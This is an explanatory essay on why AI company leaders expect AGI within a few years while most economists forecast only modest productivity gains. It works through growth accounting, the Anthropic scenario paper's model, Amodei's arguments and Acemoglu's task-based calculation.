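# Why AI companies expect AGI within years while economists expect modest growth, and how far both can be right

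## What the two groups forecast, and in what units

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. Most economists who forecast AI's effect on national output expect it to add a modest 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth over a decade. The US economy grows by roughly 2% in an ordinary year.

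In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, said that he expects AGI within two to three years (Wall Street Journal profile, also published in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*). Two years earlier Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects fourteen forecasts, of which Acemoglu's is the lowest.

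Hassabis forecast when AGI will exist, while Acemoglu forecast the cumulative change in an economic aggregate over a decade. Both could be right, or one could be badly wrong, but we can't tell which without working out how the two units relate.

### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Growth figures exclude inflation, so 2% growth means 2% more goods and services, as far as statisticians can measure them. GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked.

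An hour of work can yield more because firms have bought more equipment, or because they get more out of the workers and equipment they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to capture only the gain from using the same resources better. Economists obtain it as a remainder:

growth of TFP = growth of GDP − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of hours

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in textbook examples. If GDP grows by 2% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 0.5%, then labour productivity grows by about 1.5% and TFP by only about 0.7%.

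A forecast can look larger or smaller depending on whether it reports total factor productivity (TFP) or labour productivity. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity figures are about 50% higher because better technology makes extra equipment worth buying, and that equipment raises output per hour further. In the standard growth model, the long-run ratio of labour productivity growth to TFP growth is 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. The ratio is 1.5 when α is a third.

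The other distinction is between the level of output and its growth rate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. This estimate is about the level of output, which in 2035 would be 1.5% higher than it would have been without AI. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.15 percentage points to growth each year (the tenth root of 1.015 is about 1.0015), so an economy that would have grown by 2% a year would grow by about 2.15%. Cunningham labels such an addition "excess growth."

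In Penn Wharton's longer-range forecast, AI's addition to annual growth fades. The group put the total gain at nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, which is less than 0.08 percentage points a year from 2035 to 2055 and about half that from 2055 to 2075. The country stays richer than it would have been without AI, but its growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level.

A lasting change in the growth rate is a much bigger claim than a one-time gain in the level of output. In 2023 the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined the two in one scenario. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up about 60% of the economy, which raises the level of output by 18% (0.3 × 0.6) over ten years. They then added a percentage point to yearly growth, reasoning that more productive researchers would innovate faster. Their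 baseline without AI raises output by about a third over twenty years. With the 18% gain the rise is nearly 60%, and with the extra point of growth as well it is over 90%. The extra point keeps compounding after the level gain is complete.

### From a working system to a growth statistic

Several things have to happen after a capable AI system first runs before statistical agencies report faster growth. The system has to become cheap and reliable enough that firms would rather use it than go without. Firms then have to adopt it and reorganise work around it, because a tool that speeds up one stage of a process saves little time if the next stage runs at the old pace. Output rises only after these changes, and the agencies that compile GDP still have to record the rise.

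According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, for example, but a hospital that wants to rely on it faces device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state credentialing boards.

Unreliability is an obstacle even where no regulator is involved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. A firm can use such a system for many things, but it probably has to keep paying someone to catch the failures.

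In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly among US consumers and firms, although most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They judged the effect on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far, based on analysis done mostly in June 2026.

An AGI date belongs at the beginning of this sequence and a GDP forecast at the end. The GDP forecast is also usually an average over a fixed period, so anything that happens late in the period has less effect on it. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2028, firms need five years to put it to work, and it then adds 3 percentage points to annual growth. Growth doesn't increase until 2034, so the average addition from 2026 to 2035 is only 0.6 points, well within the range that most economists forecast.

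The low forecasts do not account for AGI. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton built theirs from estimates of which tasks generative AI can take on and how much labour cost that saves, without including a general human-level system.

AI spending can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model with and without the data-centre boom and found that construction and equipment had raised the level of US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment and imports do not add to its GDP. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027, or 0.2 points excluding semiconductors, as reported in CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Both figures measure demand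 for chips and buildings, so they would be much the same if the finished data centres turned out to be useless.

### What counts as AGI

People who predict when AGI will arrive define it differently. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this definition into breadth, which means covering many kinds of work, and autonomy, which means working without a person directing each action. Hassabis's definition requires the full cognitive range of the human brain. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The same article cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who spoke in January 2025 of AI "better than almost all humans at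 almost all tasks" within two to three years.

AGI is already here if the term is defined loosely enough. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, and days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition Marcus had shared (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has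 arrived'*). The Charter's definition is also demanding if taken literally, and a model that scores 41.4% on workflow automation does not obviously meet it.

The choice of definition changes what AGI implies for growth. If Brockman is right, AGI existed by September 2026. *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that three months later, economists at the large Wall Street firms forecast US growth of 1.9% to 2.5% for 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026. In these forecasters' view, then, AGI in Brockman's sense is compatible with ordinary growth, at least in its first year. A machine that could match every capability of the brain would be worth far more to an economy, but it is further off. Even that machine might not be able to nurse a patient or wire a house. Baily and his co-authors used an estimate that cognitive work is about 60% of the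 economy, which leaves about 40% for robots or people.

Hassabis has quickly moved his forecast earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in October. Free Press Journal notes that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so the exact sequence is uncertain. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously.

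### The forecasts side by side

Cunningham's draft collection lists the published forecasts in a single column, as yearly excess growth. Besides Acemoglu, Penn Wharton, the OECD and Baily's group, it covers the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and studies from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The top two entries are models of economies in which AI can eventually do all work, one by Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the other GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The table below gives twelve of his fourteen rows, with the units each forecast originally used.

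| Forecast | Points a year | What the figure measures | Place and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | TFP | US, ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP | US, to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | Productivity | Europe, five years |
| ECB (2025) | 0.29 | TFP | Euro area, ten years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | TFP | US, ten years |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity | Countries highly exposed to AI, such as the US and UK |
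| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | TFP at the low end, overall productivity at the high end | Ten years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Labour productivity | US, ten years after widespread adoption |
| BIS (2024) | 2.5 | GDP | Ten years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Productivity, level gain plus growth gain | Ten years |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Total growth of output | Advanced economies, full automation within 20 years |
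| GATE (2025) | 30 | Total growth of world output | World, by 2035 |

Ten of the fourteen rows in the full collection are at or below 1.5 points. The rows are not strictly comparable, and some of the mismatches are serious. Goldman's ten years begin when most businesses have adopted AI, while Acemoglu's began in 2024. The BIS economists assumed an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth and calculated the effects, so their 2.5 is partly derived from Goldman's estimate. The figures of 18 and 30 are total growth rates, which include the 2% or 3% that would have happened anyway. They are also model outputs that depend on stated assumptions. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

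AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as 25-fold, but Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is a yearly rate. If both are expressed as yearly rates, the ratio is about 250.

People inside the AI industry tend to give figures near the bottom of the table. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in five years at 15%, and in under three years at 30%.

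A March 2026 working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared the beliefs of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, above typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The typical AI company employee in the survey forecast the same growth as the typical economist, and far less than Amodei, which suggests that the disagreement is not simply between the AI industry and economists.

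The labour economist Gad Levanon expects higher growth, averaging 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The same article describes a wager on whether US output per person will, by the end of 2033, rise in a single year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a chance of about one in five. Predicting a single year of 15% growth is a much weaker claim than predicting a decade of it, but 15% is still far above any forecast in the upper half of the table.

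### Three questions that separate the forecasts

Even in the same units, the forecasts differ on how capable AI will become, how soon firms will use it, and how much output will follow. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu, who thinks work with no clear measure of success will resist automation, with Korinek, who treats difficulty as a continuous scale along which AI keeps advancing. Goldman Sachs and the OECD are closer on what AI can do and differ more over how fast firms and regulators will allow it to become useful.

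Even if everyone agreed on the other two questions, they could still disagree about how much output follows. Part of that disagreement is whether AI can speed up research itself, and so raise the growth rate permanently, or will deliver one large gain in the level of output and then stop. The 2026 survey comes close to isolating this question. Its summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. When asked to assume that scenario, the experts in the survey forecast growth of around 4% a year. Surpassing people at "many tasks" is a weaker condition than AGI in Hassabis's sense, so definitions may still explain part of the gap between that 4% and Amodei's 10% to 15%, but probably not all of it.

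## The AI companies' case for early AGI and fast growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AGI, which he prefers to call "powerful AI", is near and would transform the economy. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

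### Dates, growth figures and jobs

In the January essay Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. The next month, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three, which leaves about a 40% chance that it takes between three and ten. He also said that AGI did not yet exist, because if it did, everyone in Washington would know. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if current trends hold for another year or two.

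These dates have moved slightly later. In 2024 Amodei expected powerful AI in 2026 or perhaps 2027, and he told Patel he could be wrong by a year or two. Hassabis's forecast of 2028 or 2029 is close to Amodei's current one.

A date for AGI does not determine a growth rate, and AI companies' growth figures vary much more than their dates. In January Amodei wrote that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year "may be possible", and cited his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay was more tentative, calling 20% annual growth "a dream scenario" in a line reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering. The line comes from a section on economic development and poverty. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that rich countries already have, so a hope for them implies little about growth in the United States. In the June essay Amodei wrote of "extremely rapid and robust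 economic growth" but gave no figure.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, predicted growth of 3% to 5% a year in May 2025. That range includes the roughly 4% that experts in the 2026 survey forecast if AI progress is exceptionally rapid. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings over the decade would require only about 15% a year. Even at 15%, Douglas expects growth at least three times as fast as Clark does.

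Amodei also doubts that growth will be evenly spread. He told Patel he worries that Silicon Valley and the places socially connected to it could grow 50% a year while the rest of the world grows not much faster than now. National GDP would then understate growth in those places and overstate it in the rest of the country.

Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Unemployment would not rise by the same amount, because some of the displaced workers would find other work. He accepts that people did so in the past, as when machines took over farming, which once employed most Americans, and workers moved to factories and later to offices. He expects AI to be different because it can learn the new jobs too, and because it affects finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a graduate shut out of one can't easily switch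 to another. In June he described significant and lasting job loss as "a decent possibility".

### The argument, step by step

The argument for early AGI starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern. By his account, AI in 2023 struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026 it was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all of their coding to it. Amodei wrote that if the trend continues, which he said it might not, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

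Companies have to spend much more each year to keep the trend going. Amodei told Patel that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score on tasks such as mathematics contests. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was tripling every year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP or more. Amodei agrees that spending on training must eventually level off, because "at some point you run out of money in the economy". His forecast therefore depends on AI reaching the Nobel level before that happens, or on better methods making up for the slower growth in computing power.

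The trend also may not cover every kind of cognitive work. Developers can train a model on programming because a computer can check whether the program runs. There is no such check for a novel or a plan for a mission to Mars, and Amodei's one fundamental doubt, even over the long term, is whether models will learn to do tasks like these. He is almost sure they will, because models trained on checkable tasks already improve at the others.

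Patel objected that human workers become valuable by learning on the job. A video editor who has worked for him for six months knows his audience and his taste, while a language model might pick clips at a seven-out-of-ten level and never improve. Amodei replied that a model can read a million words of background before starting a task, which would take a person days or weeks. This seems to be enough in programming, where he has not heard many complaints that Anthropic's coding model lacks a year's experience at the company. Patel pointed out that a programmer's working knowledge is largely written down in the code. Most jobs lack such a record, so AI's success in programming may be weaker evidence about other work than Amodei thinks.

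The companies also expect AI to speed up its own development, which would make AGI arrive sooner. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and in January Amodei wrote that the company might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next without human help.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much software engineering it has automated, because engineers also set up computing clusters, test features and write memos. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion". He listed the later stages in order: AI writes all of the code, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then does all of today's tasks, and only after that does demand for software engineers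 fall by 90%. In February he estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's overall work by 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier; at 20%, a year's progress takes ten months.

Amodei used Amdahl's law to explain why AI could write 90% of the code yet speed up work by only 20%. The law, from computer engineering, says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go ten times faster; if AI did only half, it would go twice as fast. Amodei expects the speed-up to grow from 20% to 40% and beyond as Anthropic automates the remaining parts.

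These figures all come from Anthropic, and Patel gave a reason to be careful with them. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers working on software they knew well believed that AI had made them faster, but they had got about 20% less done. The trial tested older tools, so it is weak evidence about those of 2026, but it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results every few months when it releases a model. Patel then asked why the company with the best coding model had not pulled away from its rivals, who keep overtaking one another. Amodei said that a 5% advantage had been too small to notice, and that the advantage was only now becoming large enough to matter.

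Once a company has trained a powerful AI model, it can create a large workforce by running millions of copies on the same computers, whereas training a human expert takes decades and produces only one. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people, as long as they were not waiting for an experiment to finish or a customer to reply. Patel added that an AI worker can read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and that an employer can add more copies of a model that has already done the job well. He put the world's yearly wage bill at more than $50 trillion, which is some indication of how much employers might pay for a real substitute for human workers.

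Finally, Amodei expects this workforce to raise growth by speeding up scientific research, medicine, manufacturing, supply chains and finance. He expects AI to design and control robots too, and told Patel to "tack on another year or two" for that. When a machine does 99% of a job, people normally concentrate on the remaining 1% and become very productive at it. But Amodei thinks any gaps in AI's abilities will close quickly, because AI companies look for the tasks their models fail, collect examples and train the next model on them. His example is the image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a fault that many people wrongly took to be permanent.

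Some steps in this argument have better support than others. AI has a long record of improving with scale, and coding tools probably help AI companies to some extent. No comparable record supports the claim that general scientific research will speed up and that national output will then grow by 10% or more a year.

### What Amodei concedes about delay

Amodei expects a delay between the arrival of powerful AI and its full effect on growth. He described to Patel two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for diffusion, or how widely the technology is used. He expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast".

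Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can start using almost at once. Even so, start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the contract, and the tool has to pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers need to understand why it is worth $50 million and explain this to the people two levels below them, who plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Medicine takes longer still. Amodei put the rollout of Covid vaccines at a year and a half, and polio survives in a few places many decades after the first vaccine against it. In June Amodei noted that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and warned that unless governments reform the agencies, AI could overload them with candidate drugs.

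He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue could arrive one or two years after a country of geniuses exists. He could stretch that lag to five years, although he doubted it would take so long. He found it hard to imagine that the industry would not reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

Anthropic has to bet money on how long this lag will last, because it orders data centres a year or two before it uses them. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could order a matching amount of computing power. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that he gave this risk as his reason for spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies.

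Patel thought this caution didn't fit the forecast. If a country of geniuses were really one to three years away, a company should want as much computing power as it could get, but Anthropic's purchases looked to him more like those of a company that expected to wait ten years. Amodei answered that buying a year too early would ruin the company. This is reasonable, because a firm can believe that something will probably happen by 2028 and still not survive if it happens in 2029. But it also means that he is confident about the capability without being as confident about when it will affect the economy.

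Patel also suspected that firms hesitate to adopt AI because it cannot yet do the job, and that people wrongly blame slow diffusion. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, and an AI that could replace an employee should be easier to take on. Amodei thought both explanations were partly true.

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that diffusion effects "merely buy us time". He expected start-ups either to help slow-moving companies adopt AI or to take their customers. He concedes a delay of a few years but has not lowered his estimate of how fast the economy will eventually grow.

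### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that connects assumptions about AI to GDP, wages and unemployment. It compares three scenarios with a US economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year. Korinek and his colleagues present the views as their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. An earlier model by Anton Korinek, the lead author, produced growth of 18% with full automation.

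Production in their model consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task consists of many instances. Labour or capital performs each instance, whichever is cheaper. AI spreads instance by instance, so lawyers may review some contracts with AI and others without. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is set at 0.5. When it is below 1, a shortage of one kind of work limits output however cheap the other kinds become.

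Three numbers determine most of the effect on productivity. The first, *m*, is the share of work tasks that AI can affect. The second, *d*, is the share of instances of those tasks for which people actually use it, and *a* is the productivity gain on each instance, in logarithms. Wages make up about 60% of national income, so a rough version of the calculation is:

rise in TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

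For the extreme scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, close to the 13.4% in the full model. The table shows the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
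| TFP, above the no-AI path | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the latest year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 40% higher than in mid-2026, which works out at growth of about 10% a year. The 15.4% growth rate applies only to the final twelve months.

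GDP rises more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% above its no-AI path, and the extra capital adds more to GDP than the TFP gain does. The result is therefore sensitive to how quickly firms can build data centres and other equipment. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, the GDP gain in this scenario fell from 32% to 21%. When they assumed an unlimited supply at the existing rate of return, the gain was 43%.

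Office and professional workers lose the most. In the extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations falls by more than a fifth, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI. Wages in all other occupations are about 34% higher, because workers such as electricians and carers become scarce relative to everything else. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

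The paper presents the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and attaches no probabilities to them, so 32% is not Anthropic's forecast. Only the starting values come from data. AI affects 14% of tasks in mid-2026, according to an Anthropic measure of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. The share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI is set at 10%, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4% of work tasks done with AI. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by 2030, more than twenty times as much in three and a half years. In the modest one, it roughly triples.

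Even the modest scenario has faster growth than economists' lowest forecasts. Its TFP gain of 0.7% by 2030 is about what Acemoglu allowed for a full ten years. The paper groups Penn Wharton's forecast of a 1.5% rise in GDP by 2035 with the substantial scenario, but it is much closer to the modest one.

The extreme scenario assumes less capable AI than Amodei expects. Cognitive occupations make up about 62% of employment, so an AI that can affect 50% of all work tasks still can't affect a fifth of cognitive work in 2030. The paper also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Growth still passes 15%, because AI more than doubles productivity on nearly a third of all tasks within a few years and investment rises to match.

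Faster science, which is central to Amodei's argument, adds almost nothing even in the extreme scenario, where AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The paper explains that research still depends on physical work that AI cannot do, such as running experiments, and that extra research takes years to build up into better technology. It treats the result as a lower bound because it leaves out some of the ways in which automation and research reinforce each other. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, growth of 15% by 2030 would have to come from AI doing existing work more cheaply, and new discoveries would matter mainly after that.

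The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises. If one cognitive worker in five or six lost their job, consumers would probably cut their spending, and the paper acknowledges that its model cannot produce that kind of downturn. The extreme GDP figure may therefore be too high, even if every assumption about AI is correct.

The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults, conducted in August 2026. Running their answers through the model gave a median result of GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would.

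Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so slow growth in 2026 and 2027 would be consistent with all of them. Korinek and colleagues conclude that none can yet be ruled out.

### The companies' interest in high expectations

AI companies raise money on what investors expect AI to do, so their leaders have a motive to predict early AGI and fast growth. Amodei's critics also distrust his warnings. Quartz described the January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports a familiar complaint that he stokes fear to protect Anthropic's market position or slow its competitors. Ojha rejects this and sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

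That reply depends on a judgement of Amodei's character, which outsiders cannot easily check. His proposals are easier to assess. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June Amodei went further and asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, including any of Anthropic's. He also suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. A company interested only in its share price would be unlikely to ask for either, though strict rules can also suit a large firm that can afford to comply with them. The prediction about entry-level jobs is similarly ambiguous, since it alarms the public but also gives employers an idea of how much they might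 save.

Because Amodei has a motive to exaggerate, his past forecasts are worth checking. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, says he was right about the general pace of AI to within a year or two, but had earlier been too aggressive about AI coding, or at least about how fast people would adopt it. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to tell from one with a generally well-educated person. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he had also assumed that such a system would be able to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not done so.

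## How economists arrive at small effects

Many of the low forecasts come from multiplying the share of work that AI will change by the cost saving on that work. Daron Acemoglu's version of this calculation is the best known, and other forecasters have reused his formula, his inputs or both. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that within ten years AI will affect 4.6% of the work done in the United States and make it 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying these figures gives his estimate that AI will raise TFP by 0.66% over the whole decade.

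The widely quoted figure of 0.71% comes from the draft he circulated in April 2024. The published version uses a lower labour share of costs, 0.535, while the draft must have used about 0.57 to produce 0.71%. The calculations below use the published figures.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu gets from individual tasks to the whole economy with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, a small improvement in one task raises TFP by the percentage saved on the task's cost, multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Adding up over all tasks gives:

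growth of TFP = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × percentage saved on its cost)

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. AI would also change prices and move some bookkeepers into other work, but the formula can ignore both effects when the changes are small and markets are competitive. In such markets, people already work roughly where they produce the most value, so moving a few of them barely changes total output. The result is also the same whether AI replaces the bookkeeper or helps her work faster, as long as the saving is the same.

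The theorem explains how an impressive technology can have a small effect on the economy. Copywriters, for example, make up about 0.17% of the US workforce, according to AI Frontiers. If their share of GDP is similar, halving the cost of everything they write would raise TFP by less than 0.1%.

The formula is less reliable for large changes. If AI made half of all work nearly free, each task's share of GDP would change a lot, and the old shares would be the wrong weights. The approximation is good enough for an effect as small as the one Acemoglu found, but not for changes as large as those Amodei expects.

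### Where the inputs come from

The full calculation has four inputs:

20% of work exposed × 23% of that worth automating = 4.6% of work affected

27% of labour costs saved × 0.535 (labour's share of costs) = 14.4% of total costs saved

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 20% is based on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 job tasks from a US government database. Acemoglu used a version of these ratings that scores how much of each task AI could do, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. The scores allow for software that developers might build on top of language models, so they include some progress beyond 2023. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if it scored above 50%, and weighted each occupation by its total wages. The cut-off matters because *GPTs are GPTs* also found, using a looser standard, that AI could do at least part of about half of all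 tasks.

The 23% comes from research on computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues asked workers how accurate a system would have to be to do their visual tasks, estimated what such a system would cost, and compared this with the wages it would save. One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of the bakers' time, so a camera system that did this would save around $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Across US businesses, visual tasks account for 1.6% of pay, and automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that.

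Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% for computer vision at the costs of the time, but Acemoglu applied it to all AI over the next ten years. He acknowledged that this was a significant step and said he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends using computer vision as a guide to language models, arguing that computer vision has a longer history and better cost data, and that the two are similar enough to have similar economic effects. It reports that AI could technically do 80% of visual tasks, but that the cost of adapting a system to each business reduces the share worth automating to 23%.

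Acemoglu got the 27% saving in labour costs by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, professionals finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In the other, customer-service workers resolved queries about 14% faster with a custom AI tool, although the best fifth didn't speed up. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster, because the task was narrow and Copilot had been extensively trained for it. Copilot then ran on Codex, a model from the GPT-3 family.

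None of these inputs measures an AI system newer than GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The calculation therefore mostly estimates what the AI of 2022 and 2023 would save on existing work.

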